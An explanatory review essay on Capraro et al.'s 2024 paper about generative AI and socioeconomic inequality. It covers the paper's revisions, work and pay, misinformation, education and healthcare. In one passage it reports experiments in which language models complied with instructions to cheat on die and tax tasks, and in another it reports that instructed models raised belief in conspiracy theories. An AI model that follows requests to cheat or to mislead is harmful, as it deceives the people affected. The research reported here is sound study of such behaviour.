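# Capraro et al. (2024) on generative AI, socioeconomic inequality and policy

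## The paper, its authors and its reception

In *The impact of generative artificial intelligence on socioeconomic inequalities and policy making*, Capraro, Lentsch and colleagues (2024) ask whether generative AI will reduce or increase socioeconomic inequality. Generative AI produces new text, images, audio, video or code on request. The best-known kind is the large language model, which developers train on large amounts of text and use in chatbots such as ChatGPT. The 18-page article has 33 authors, led by the psychologist Valerio Capraro of the University of Milan-Bicocca, and appeared in *PNAS Nexus*, a journal that Oxford University Press publishes for the US National Academy of Sciences. The authors present no new data. They survey some 160 works, propose research questions and end with six policy recommendations.

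Capraro et al. describe ways generative AI could reduce inequality and ways it could increase it in each of four areas: information, work, education and healthcare. In education, for example, a chatbot tutor could give individual help to pupils in large classes, where a teacher has little time for each of them. But pupils need a device, a connection and some skill to use the tutor, so the digital divide between those who have these things and those who do not could also become a gap in learning. They think the outcome depends on how people design and deploy the technology and on what governments do about it. They borrow the historian Melvin Kranzberg's motto that technology is neither good nor bad, nor neutral.

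Socioeconomic inequality usually means differences between people or groups in income, education, health and access to resources. Capraro and colleagues never settle on a definition and use the term very broadly. Their cases include the pay of more and less educated workers, the treatment of Black and White patients, how often male and female students use ChatGPT, and the position of small firms against large ones. These are all worth studying, but they have no common scale. Nobody can subtract a rise in some patients' insurance premiums from a gain in the productivity of novice call-centre workers. Capraro and colleagues therefore could not have told readers whether inequality will rise or fall overall, and they do not try to.

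### From preprint to journal

Capraro and colleagues posted the manuscript on SSRN and arXiv, two servers where researchers share papers before peer review. The first arXiv version, dated 16 December 2023, lists 31 authors. *PNAS Nexus* received the manuscript three days later, accepted it on 3 May 2024 and published it on 11 June, according to the dates on the article's first page. Capraro and colleagues also revised the arXiv version that May. ChatGPT was just over a year old when they submitted the manuscript, and GPT-4 was the strongest language model in the studies they cite.

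They softened the tone a good deal in those months. In the first abstract they aimed to "warn" readers and promised an overview of "probable" impacts. In the published one they aimed to "highlight" how AI could worsen inequality, and they called the impacts "potential". They also changed the claim that generative AI "improves" diagnostics to say that it "might improve" them.

The authors softened some of their hopes as well as their warnings. In December 2023 they saw reasons to believe that healthcare led by AI would be less prone to discrimination than healthcare led by people. By June they wrote only that patients from stigmatised groups might have better experiences when AI has a part in some decisions, and they followed this with a longer discussion of biased medical data. They also became less pessimistic about teachers. They had first written that generative AI may add to teachers'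 burdens, but later wrote that it was unclear whether it would add to them or relieve them. Peer reviewers may well have asked for some of these changes.

They also moved information from last to first in the order of topics. In the published version, work, education and healthcare follow as areas that depend on information and so are affected "downstream". The first version opened with Stephen Hawking's remark that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. The authors cut the quotation but overlooked a reference to it in their conclusion, which still mentions it as something they "noted at the beginning", now without Hawking's name.

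Two authors joined between the versions, Werner Kunz and Stefanie Paluch, who both work on marketing. The later version also has a new passage on "corporate digital responsibility", which covers how firms weigh the cost of handling data and AI ethically against what they gain in trust and reputation. The passage draws on an article that Kunz co-wrote in 2023. The statement of contributions credits Kunz and Paluch with ideas, research and editing, but not with the original draft.

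### Who wrote which part

Judging by their departments and research, nine of the 33 authors are psychologists and six are economists. Five work on education and three on marketing, and two work in a surgery laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania. The others come from law, media studies, management and several kinds of behavioural and computing research.

The citations give a fair idea of who contributed what. The pages on work draw heavily on research by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, both of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In a series of papers with the economist Pascual Restrepo, Acemoglu has argued that automation harms workers less when new tasks replace the old ones, and that since the 1980s too few new tasks have appeared for people without a college education. He and Johnson took up the same theme in their 2023 book *Power and Progress*. The article's main distinction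 on work, between AI that replaces workers and AI that makes them more capable, comes from this research. The policy section also draws on a 2023 memo about "pro-worker AI" that the two wrote with the economist David Autor.

In October 2024, four months after the article came out, Acemoglu and Johnson shared the Nobel memorial prize in economics with James Robinson for research on how institutions form and affect prosperity. The prize adds to the authors' standing, but it was not for work on AI.

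On misinformation, the article draws on research by Sander van der Linden of the University of Cambridge into inoculation, or "prebunking", which tests whether people who have seen weakened examples of manipulation will recognise the real thing later. Karen Douglas of the University of Kent contributes her work on conspiracy theories. The discussion of education uses a 2022 review by Selin Akgun and Christine Greenhow, both co-authors of the article, and Neil Selwyn's research on the extra, mostly invisible work that teachers do to keep classroom technology running. In the healthcare section, much of the discussion of trust comes from Chiara Longoni's research on why patients resist medical AI, for instance because they believe that a machine cannot take account of what is unique about them. The warning about chatbots as companions is based on Julianne Holt-Lunstad's studies of loneliness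 and mortality.

This is a sensible way to cover so many fields, and probably the only practical one, but it leaves the authors judging their own research. They write, for example, that prebunking often works better than correcting a falsehood afterwards, but the only study they cite for this is a 2017 paper by Jolley and Douglas on conspiracy theories about vaccines, which is a narrow base for a general claim. The reference list of December 2023 also included a systematic review and meta-analysis of inoculation by Lu and colleagues. The published list omits it, perhaps only to save space, since many other references were cut too. The authors do not always favour their own work, however. Capraro has tested ways of getting people to think about accuracy before they share news, and they acknowledge that such interventions typically have modest effects.

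The authors declare no competing interest. Most of the funding they list comes from public research bodies, universities and foundations. However, Acemoglu acknowledges support from Google, among others, and Jay Van Bavel, a psychologist at New York University, acknowledges support from Jigsaw, a Google unit. Another co-author, Siddharth Suri, works at Microsoft Research. So two of the companies with the most at stake in the subject have some tie to the authors. There is little sign that this softened the text. The authors name Microsoft and Google as the dominant firms, worry that a few firms will decide the direction of generative AI, and suggest that users should be paid for their data or helped to support competitors.

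Co-author Jim Everett remarks in *The impact of generative artificial intelligence on socioeconomic inequalities*, a University of Kent web page about the article, that many of the authors may differ in how optimistic or pessimistic they are about AI and inequality. That may help to explain the article's thesis, since people who disagree about whether AI will help can still agree that it could either help or harm. Almost any outcome is compatible with that thesis, so the article is interesting mainly for the particular mechanisms and studies it discusses.

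### The research tables

The authors are most specific in four tables of research proposals, one for each area, with 24 rows in total. The first version had only a list of broad directions. For the journal version, they added to each direction a question, an experiment or other study that could answer it, and a "trade-off", their term for a reason the result could plausibly go either way.

In one row of the healthcare table, the authors ask whether health apps that use AI can improve access to care in rural communities with few doctors and clinics. They propose to introduce an app in some communities and compare residents' health, access to care and management of their own conditions with those of a control group that does not use it. The trade-off they note is that apps could help a great deal, but poor internet connections and weak digital skills might limit the benefit and "even widen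 disparities".

This format works well because it forces the authors to say what evidence would count. But the experiment they sketch would show only whether the app helps rural communities on average. To find out whether it widens disparities, researchers would also have to compare people with good connections to people without them, or rural patients to urban ones, which the authors do not propose. Several other rows have the same gap. The authors propose to measure whether AI cuts the hours teachers spend preparing lessons or doctors spend on records, but not which teachers or doctors gain.

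The authors even dropped a proposal about inequality from the education table before publication. In December 2023, they listed equal access to AI tools, particularly for students in underprivileged or remote areas, as a direction for research. The published table instead lists the diversity of educational experiences and outcomes, and the study they attach to it is about creativity. The change is odd because the article's abstract names the digital divide as the main risk in education.

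### What a review of this kind can establish

The journal labels the article a "Review". It is a narrative review, meaning that the authors chose which research to discuss, without searching systematically or combining the results into one estimate. In a systematic review, the authors state which databases and search terms they used and their rules for including or excluding studies, so that another team could repeat the search. A meta-analysis also pools the results of comparable studies to estimate the size of an effect.

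Capraro and colleagues do not describe a literature search. Their article can show that an effect has occurred at least once, in a particular company or experiment. It can also bring together findings from economics, psychology and medicine, which few specialists would do on their own, and point out where research is missing. It cannot establish how large an effect is on average, how likely each outcome is, or how many studies found the opposite.

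Capraro et al. state no rule for including studies, which matters most where they generalise from a few agreeing results. They describe four studies in which AI assistance helped weaker or less experienced workers most, and they name the pattern "inverse skill bias". This agreement is a good reason to take the idea seriously, but because the authors chose the four studies, it is hard to know whether others would have agreed. They do hedge, writing that the tools are in their infancy and that inequality might fall "if these trends continue".

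A second limit is that, despite the paper's title, a fair amount of its evidence is not about generative AI. In healthcare, the authors cite a model that predicts knee pain from X-rays, a study of AI assistance in reading colonoscopy videos, and an algorithm for allocating care that favoured White patients over Black patients with the same health risk. These studies are evidence about medical AI in general, and in particular about how the choice of data and targets can create or remove bias. They are weaker evidence about chatbots, which patients can use at home and which fail in different ways.

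Readers have to check the sources themselves when a review covers this much ground. In the first version, the authors suggested that members of stigmatised groups might be more willing to use AI-led healthcare because they would worry less about how their identity affects their treatment. They cited a 2012 Danish study on early referral for chronic kidney disease, which, judging by its title, is unrelated. They removed the citation before publication but kept the suggestion, which now has no source of its own.

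### Early notice

Some of the first attention came from curators of research on technology and policy. The Living Library, a digest about innovation in governance, published the article's abstract as a post titled *The impact of generative artificial intelligence on socioeconomic inequalities and policy making*. The post uses the early version of the abstract, in which the authors "warn" about probable impacts. The Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, lists the paper in the citation collection of Just Tech, its programme on technology and society.

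The University of Kent went further than either by publishing its own summary. It presents the article as a call for action and stresses that AI may intensify inequality if governments lack effective policies. That is a fair reading of the policy section, though it gives the fears more weight than the final abstract does. None of these notices tests the article's claims. They show that people thought the subject worth sharing, which is a much lower bar than relying on a finding in later research or in a law.

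## How generative AI could change work and pay

Capraro and colleagues contrast automation with AI that makes workers more capable or gives them new tasks, which they call human-complementary or pro-worker AI. The same language model can serve either purpose. A company could let it answer customers by itself, or have it suggest replies to an employee who decides what to send.

Earlier digital technology favored educated workers. Personal computers mostly made educated people more productive, while industrial robots took over repetitive tasks that less-educated people often did. Economists call this skill-biased technological change because it raises the productivity and pay of educated workers more than those of others.

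Automation that makes firms much more productive can lower prices and create demand for workers elsewhere. Capraro et al. worry particularly about "so-so technologies", such as self-checkout kiosks and automated phone systems, which displace workers but add little or no productivity. A shop with self-checkouts needs fewer cashiers, but its customers now do the scanning, and the shop saves too little to cut prices much or hire other staff. Capraro et al. think that AI development currently leans towards automation, and they ask whether firms will also use AI to create well-paid new tasks, especially for people without a college education.

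### Why weaker workers might gain most

The hopeful argument is that an AI tool supplies expertise that weaker workers lack, so they improve more than colleagues who already had it, and the gap in their output shrinks. If employers reward the extra output, the pay gap shrinks too. The four studies that Capraro et al. cite for inverse skill bias support the argument as far as output, but none of the results they report is about pay.

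The clearest example of a tool spreading expertise comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied a large software company that introduced a chat assistant in stages, which let them compare support agents who had it with those who didn't yet. The assistant monitored each chat and suggested replies. Agents with access resolved 14% more issues per hour on average. Novices and less-skilled agents improved by about 34%, while experienced agents hardly improved. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. The researchers found suggestive evidence that this was probably because the assistant's suggestions spread the best agents' practices to newer agents.

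Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants access to GPT-4 for complex, knowledge-intensive tasks. Consultants with below-average performance improved by 43% and those above average by 17%. But some tasks were beyond GPT-4 because they involved incomplete information and required consultants to cross-check sources and draw on experience. Consultants who used AI gave fewer correct answers on these tasks. Weaker workers may also be worse at recognizing such tasks, in which case the people who gain most from AI would also be the most likely to be misled by it.

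In an experiment by Peng and colleagues, programmers using GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, finished a task in 71 minutes on average, against 161 minutes for those without it. Copilot most helped programmers who were less experienced, who were older, or who spent more hours a day coding. These results fit inverse skill bias less well than Capraro and colleagues suggest, since people who code for more hours a day are not obviously less skilled. The fourth study, by Noy and Zhang, fits better. People who used ChatGPT for a writing task worked faster and wrote better, and the weaker writers gained more. Users also reported higher job satisfaction and more confidence in their abilities.

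### From better output to better pay

Suppose that two writers, Mara and Tom, score 4 and 6 out of 10 without AI, and that AI raises their scores by the same percentages as the consultants', 43% for Mara and 17% for Tom. Mara's score rises to 4 × 1.43 = 5.72 and Tom's to 6 × 1.17 = 7.02, so the gap between them falls from 2 points to 1.30. A larger percentage gain for Mara would not always narrow the gap, because she starts from a lower score. If she had improved by 25%, still well above Tom's 17%, she would have reached 5.00 and the gap would have grown slightly, to 2.02.

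Now suppose a client needs copy that scores at least 5.5. Before AI, the client paid Tom $30 an hour because few writers were good enough, while Mara earned $20 for simpler work. With AI, both are good enough, so the client can offer $22 an hour. Mara would accept, and Tom has to match her or find a client who will pay extra for a 7. If there are many writers like Mara, competition could keep the rate at $20, and she would gain nothing. If writers like Tom also start bidding for the simpler work, her pay could fall below $20. The pay gap between the two has closed mainly because Tom earns less, and the client keeps the difference.

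Capraro and colleagues warn that the wage gains "may never be realized" if firms take advantage of workers being easier to interchange. Taxi driving is a real example, which Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) discuss in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*. With ride-hailing apps, drivers no longer needed to know a city's streets or own a taxi licence. Between 2000 and 2018, the number of taxi and chauffeur drivers in the United States rose by around 60%, while their average earnings fell relative to those of other workers. The three economists think the apps probably explain both changes. New drivers gained a job that may have paid better than their alternatives, at the expense of existing drivers.

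Capraro et al. (2024) also caution that the digital divide affects workers and firms as well as pupils, so generative AI tools could narrow gaps among those who have them while leaving everyone else further behind. They expect little direct benefit for poorer countries in the near term, because these countries have invested too little in digital infrastructure, local researchers and digital skills. But they think automatic translation and AI search could eventually help people there find remote work and information.

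Capraro et al. also worry that generative AI could erode expertise. If a chatbot makes a skill less valuable, fewer people will spend years acquiring it. More workers would then compete for lower-skilled work, which would push down its wages, and firms would run short of people with the basic knowledge that some tasks still require. This is plausible, but only studies that follow people over many years could show whether it happens. There is a little evidence against it, since Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found signs that an AI assistant may have helped support agents learn.

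### Later experiments

The customer support result has held up. In the version published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) report an average productivity gain of 15% among 5,172 agents. Less-skilled and less-experienced agents again improved in both speed and quality. The most skilled became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly, which accounts for some of the levelling.

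It is unclear whether such results can offset skill-biased technological change, which concerns the gap between people with more and less education, who mostly do different jobs. The studies of support agents and consultants compared people within one job. AI could narrow the differences among consultants and still raise their pay relative to cleaners'. One randomised experiment, *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, compared people with different levels of education on the same general task. The more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher without AI and 0.139 higher with it, so about three-quarters of the gap disappeared. This supports the 2024 claim better than any of the four studies in the article. Still, employers hire for particular jobs, and many of those are closed to people without a degree, however well they perform on a general task.

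In other settings, stronger performers gain more. Roldán-Monés gives an example in *When GenAI Increases Inequality*, published in *Management Science* in November 2026. The details here come from the 2024 working paper of the same title. In the spring of 2023, 142 Spanish undergraduates competed in debates on economic policy. Nobody could use ChatGPT in the first round. Roldán-Monés then gave a random half of the students access to it and 20 minutes of training. Three expert judges, who knew nothing about the experiment, scored recordings of each debate.

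Students with access to ChatGPT scored 2.2% higher on average, a difference that could be due to chance. Students on merit scholarships scored 12% higher with it, while the others gained a statistically insignificant 1.7%. When Roldán-Monés divided the students by their first-round scores, the top half gained 5.2% and the bottom half gained nothing. ChatGPT helped weaker students make their case more clearly, but it did not improve their ability to rebut an opponent.

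Roldán-Monés's proposed explanation is that a support agent can paste a suggested reply into a chat, which makes a weak agent about as good as the tool, whereas a debater has to pick out the useful points, remember them and adapt them to what the opponent says. The sample was small, the students were all at selective institutions, and ChatGPT-3.5 was new to more than half of them. However, Roldán-Monés also points to a field experiment in Kenya by Otis and colleagues, who gave small business owners AI-generated advice over several months and found that the better performers benefited more. Like debaters, business owners benefit from advice only to the extent that they can use it well. Inverse skill bias may therefore depend on the task, and the article's four studies mostly tested tasks where a worker could use the AI's output almost unchanged.

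### Hiring and pay since ChatGPT

Experiments on people who already have jobs cannot show who gets hired. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied employment using US payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how far language models could do or speed up their tasks. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). There was no comparable gap among experienced workers, and total employment in the sample grew.

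Firms did this mainly by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. That is compatible with the finding that novices gain most from AI, because a tool can help the novices a company hires and also reduce how many it hires. For example, if AI makes novice support agents 34% more productive, three can resolve as many issues as four did before, so the company may hire only three unless customers have more issues to resolve. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen suggest another possible explanation, which is that AI replaces graduates' textbook knowledge more easily than the practical knowledge people acquire on the job.

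The researchers do not present the 19% as a causal effect of AI. Employment in exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic, and the gap is larger in these payroll records than in national surveys. In their main regression, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but by only 9 once they accounted for each occupation's share of college graduates. Still, the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's model Claude mostly to automate tasks. Employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced workers, where people use it mostly to complement their own work. This is good evidence that the distinction between automation and complementarity matters for employment, though the size of the effect remains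 uncertain.

Danish evidence makes it less clear that AI caused the fall in hiring. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024. They also found declining employment of early-career workers in exposed occupations. If AI were replacing these workers directly, their employment should have fallen more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, but it did not. The comparison could miss an effect if firms held back on hiring in anticipation of AI, and the data end before AI agents came into wide use.

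Humlum and Vestergaard also tested whether higher output led to higher pay. They found no effect of chatbot use on average earnings or hours, and can rule out effects larger than 2%. This holds even for people who used chatbots daily or reported large productivity gains. Most users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Some moved to better-paid occupations, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other workers. They were too few to raise the average.

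In *AI and employment in Australia* (2026), Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations found weaker signs of change. Employment grew by 5.6% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI between November 2022 and February 2026, against 9.5% in the least exposed fifth. But many of the exposed jobs are clerical ones that were already in decline, and the department's estimate of AI's effect is no longer statistically significant when it uses other measures of exposure. Employment of people aged 20 to 24 grew slightly faster than that of older workers. However, Gross (2026), in *Kookaburras in the Coal Mine?*, used national payroll data up to October 2025 and found that hiring had weakened more in exposed occupations, with a much larger difference for younger workers. Gross found almost no relationship between exposure and earnings growth.

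AI has not changed average pay much in either direction in any of the three countries, and the evidence on pay is more consistent than the evidence on jobs. These studies compare occupations, or users with non-users, so they could miss a narrowing of the pay gap between strong and weak workers in the same job. But Danish workers who used chatbots every day should have seen the wage gains hoped for in the 2024 article, and they did not.

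### Which technologies favour workers

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who co-wrote the 2024 article, returned to the subject in February 2026 with David Autor. The three economists call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Expertise earns a high wage only if someone needs it and few people have it. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but crossing guards earn around $40,000 a year and controllers about $145,000, mainly because controllers need years of training and crossing guards need days. The economists use this idea to sort technologies into five categories, and they illustrate most of them with the work of electricians.

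| Type of technology | Example in Acemoglu and colleagues | Effect on the value of expertise | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Could rise or fall | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster electric cable stripper | Could rise or fall | Ambiguous |
| Automation | A robot installs the cable | Falls | No |
| New task-creating | Fibre optics and occupancy sensors require new skills | Rises | Yes |
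| Expertise-levelling | A blood oximeter lets a technician do what once took several specialists | Rises for newcomers, may fall for those already expert | Ambiguous |

The economists regard only technology that creates new tasks as unambiguously pro-worker. A better cable stripper lets an electrician do more in an hour, but the electrician may earn less if the price of the work falls far enough. A robot takes the task away from the electrician. Fibre optics gave electricians work that nobody had done before, so they gained without taking anything from other workers.

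Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024. Many were arguably new, but most were in warehousing and delivery and paid little because almost anyone could learn them. Acemoglu and colleagues count these jobs as more work rather than new work, which makes their rule about new tasks true partly by definition. They also note that since 1980 much of the new work has gone to professionals, technicians and managers. New tasks can therefore raise the value of expertise while widening the gap between education groups.

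The chat assistant in the customer support study is largely an expertise-levelling tool. It helps novices do what experienced agents could already do, as the oximeter does for technicians, and so increases competition for the experienced. In the 2024 article, Acemoglu and Johnson joined their co-authors in expressing a cautious hope that such tools might reverse inequality in incomes and jobs and "rebuild the middle class", a phrase they cited from other work. They also described how employers could hold wages down, but they treated greater gains for weaker workers as a reason for optimism in themselves. By 2026, Acemoglu and Johnson considered levelling good for some workers and bad for others, and they looked to new tasks for gains that do not come at other workers' expense. They had retreated considerably from the idea that inverse skill bias could enlarge the middle class, which was probably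 wise given the Danish results.

### From assistants to agents

All four studies in the 2024 article tested assistants, which help a person do a job. Agents can carry out a whole job from instructions. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often agents complete real, paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time did so on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic published a score of 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

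This weakens one of the arguments in the February 2026 paper. Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to be better at collaboration than at automation in most cases, because a tool that works alone must be nearly flawless, while one that helps an expert can be useful despite its errors. But even with a success rate of 41.3%, an agent can be worth trying first if it is cheap enough, since a client can check its work and hire a freelancer when it fails. Freelancers would then lose the projects that agents do well and keep the rest.

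The evidence for inverse skill bias is about which workers improve most when they use a tool, so it does not apply when an agent finishes a project alone and the freelancer who would have done it does not use the tool. Weaker freelancers may well be the first to lose work, if clients give agents the simpler projects. The remaining skill is choosing projects for agents, instructing them and checking what they produce, and someone with little expertise could in principle sell such work to clients for the first time. The debating experiment suggests that stronger performers might be better at managing agents, but the evidence is thin because the students were using ChatGPT-3.5 to prepare five minutes of speech.

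## How it could change information, education and healthcare

Capraro and colleagues say generative AI can make access to information more equal because it can translate a page, read it aloud or shorten it for someone with a cognitive disability. They also hope AI search will help people with slow connections, because one request can replace a series of searches and page visits.

The same technology makes misinformation cheaper to produce. A propagandist who once had to pay writers can now generate thousands of messages and adapt each one to its reader. Capraro and colleagues cite research in which people largely could not tell AI text from human text, and AI produced more convincing misinformation than people did. They say much less about why this would increase socioeconomic inequality. Their one example of a susceptible group is Trump voters in 2016, a group defined by politics rather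 than income. They cite no evidence that poorer or less educated people are more likely to believe AI-generated falsehoods.

### Remedies for misinformation

Capraro et al. (2024) doubt that the usual remedies for misinformation will be enough. Labels on AI-generated content can make people doubt true content as well. Reminding people to think about accuracy helps only if they can tell whether a story is true. Teaching people in advance to spot misinformation, known as inoculation, may also do little against a fake with no obvious flaw or against persuasion by a bot in a private conversation.

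Capraro et al. also suggest using AI against misinformation, and cite an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that persuaded them. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence and argued against the theory over three rounds of conversation, while a control group talked with the model about something unrelated. The treatment reduced belief by about 20%, so a person who started at 80 on the 100-point scale would typically end near 64. The effect was still present two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs*.

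The journal *Science* issued an expression of concern about the experiment in 2026. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. That September, Costello and colleagues released corrected data covering 2,044 believers, and the reduction is still about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The finding is therefore probably sound.

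Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that these conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories even among people who thought they were talking to a human. The effect therefore does not seem to depend on people trusting a machine more than a person. This suggests that the arguments themselves persuade people, and a model can also argue for a falsehood.

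Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, studied 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. They instructed language models to argue for or against it, and the models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Participants rated the models that promoted conspiracies as more informative, and afterwards trusted AI more than participants whose models argued against them. The models became much less effective at promoting conspiracies when the researchers told them to give only accurate information, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. Capraro and colleagues worried that a chatbot meant to correct false beliefs might hallucinate new ones, but the 2026 experiments suggest they should have worried more about people who instruct a model to mislead. Later corrections reversed the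 effect, but outside an experiment someone would have to find the misled people and correct them.

### Elections and the quality of the web

Capraro and colleagues note that commentators had dubbed the 2024 US presidential election "The Deepfake Election". They give the example of Ron DeSantis's campaign for the Republican nomination, which used fake images of Donald Trump hugging the public health official Anthony Fauci. The label was premature, at least for paid advertising. According to a count reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (Nieman Lab, 2026), political campaigns and groups spent that amount in the 2026 midterms, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, which implies a 2024 total below $63,000. The count excludes fakes that people spread for free, which may have mattered more in 2024.

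Many of the 2026 ads were not deepfakes. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Fortune, 2026) describes uses that range from substitutes for stock footage to a fabricated monologue by a Texas Senate candidate. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, more than 70% of which did not disclose it. These figures show that campaigns are using AI, but they don't measure whether it deceived voters or changed votes.

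A slower danger is that the web could become what Capraro et al. call an "average of averages". They argue that chatbots give roughly average answers because they learn from text on the internet. If businesses use chatbots to mass-produce pages that rank well in search engines, later models will learn from those pages, and original contributions will become harder to find. They also cite evidence that people post fewer questions on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, now that ChatGPT can answer the basic ones. Other programmers can read the answers posted there, but they usually can't read someone else's chat.

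Today's best models can do far better than average, but that may not help much, because a firm that wants only clicks has little reason to pay for an original page. People who depend on free information would lose most, though the authors do not connect this to inequality.

### Cheating through a machine

Capraro and colleagues left open whether people behave less ethically when they can hand a decision to AI. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) ran 13 experiments on this question, reported in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan co-wrote both papers.

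In the main task, participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. When they reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. About 75% were honest when they had to specify which number a machine should report for each roll, about 50% when they chose example data to train the machine, and only about 15% when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". People evidently found it easier to cheat when they did not have to state the lie explicitly.

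The 2024 article asked whether people cheat more through AI than through other people. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, they mostly did not. Köbis and colleagues found no reliable difference in the die task. In a tax task, participants intended machines to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents to declare 85.0%.

The agents themselves differed far more. Human agents followed only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money, while language models followed about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die task. The models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and current ones may refuse more often. The sums at stake were also tiny. But an employer who wants something dishonest done has often had to find a willing employee, and a compliant AI agent would remove that obstacle.

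### Tutors and over-reliance

In education, Capraro and colleagues see chatbot tutors as a remedy for the failings of massive open online courses, which gave more people access to teaching but little practice or personal support. A tutor that adapts to each student can identify a basic idea the student has missed and return to it. They cite a review in which students who used such personalised systems scored higher on tests in several cases. They also fear that students will rely on AI so much that they lose the ability to work or think independently.

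Capraro et al. also raise concerns about unequal use, citing a study in which female students reported using ChatGPT less often than male students. They suggest that this could affect female students' grades now and their careers later. Ford and Ford (2026), in *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?*, found a similar gap among American adults. In the Census Bureau survey they analysed, 61% of men and 53% of women reported that their household had used AI in the previous two months. They attribute the gap mainly to differences among less-educated respondents. Because the question covered whole households, it may understate how much individual men and women differ.

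Using AI less is a disadvantage only if AI helps students learn, and there is little good evidence on whether it does. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Education Week, 2026) describes a Stanford review that found 1,686 papers on the subject, only 52 of which could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. If students with attentive teachers or parents are more likely to ask for explanations instead of answers, equal access to AI could still widen the gap in learning.

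### Bans or new curricula

Capraro and colleagues consider it short-sighted to argue about whether schools should ban or allow AI. They want a "curricular revolution" in which pupils learn to write and reason both with and without AI, to write good prompts, and to criticise what a chatbot produces. They especially emphasise fact-checking. In one study of more than 3,000 American high school students and undergraduates, 96% did not know how to judge whether a website was trustworthy. Schools could, for example, teach lateral reading, which means leaving an unfamiliar site to read about it in other sources.

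The two largest US school districts have since moved to restrict students' use of generative AI. In September 2026, New York City, whose earlier ban Capraro et al. mention, announced a ban in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, as Education Week (2026) reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*. The Stanford review gives some support to keeping AI from doing pupils' work, but a complete ban also rules out using it for explanations and practice. And because schools cannot easily enforce a ban at home, pupils may have to learn about AI from their families, whose knowledge of it varies widely.

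Part of the case for new curricula is that people will need higher-order skills such as critical judgement and fact-checking, which AI "cannot reliably perform". This premise is now outdated. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) describes how he found it with the company's model Claude. Finding such a proof requires judging which ideas are worth pursuing. Capraro et al. also want pupils to understand language models as statistical machines that calculate correlations between words, but a pupil who learned only that would badly underestimate what the models can do.

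A computer can check a proof, however, in a way that it cannot check a history essay. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. The premise may still be partly true of the essays and arguments that make up much of schoolwork.

Capraro et al. (2024) point out that pupils still had to learn algebra after calculators arrived. Calculators were already better at arithmetic than any pupil, but schools kept teaching both skills because a person who has never practised them cannot tell which calculation to do or notice an absurd result. The same reasoning applies to writing and fact-checking, however good AI becomes at them.

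### Better diagnosis and biased data

In healthcare, generative AI could help both doctors and patients. In one experiment that Capraro and colleagues describe, physicians assessed cases of chest pain and then reconsidered their answers after reading advice from GPT-4. Their decisions became more accurate and showed less gender and race bias. In another, evaluators preferred ChatGPT's answers to medical questions on Reddit over physicians' answers 79% of the time, for both quality and empathy. According to The Next Web, a 2026 Pew Research Center survey found that 20% of US chatbot users already use them for medical advice.

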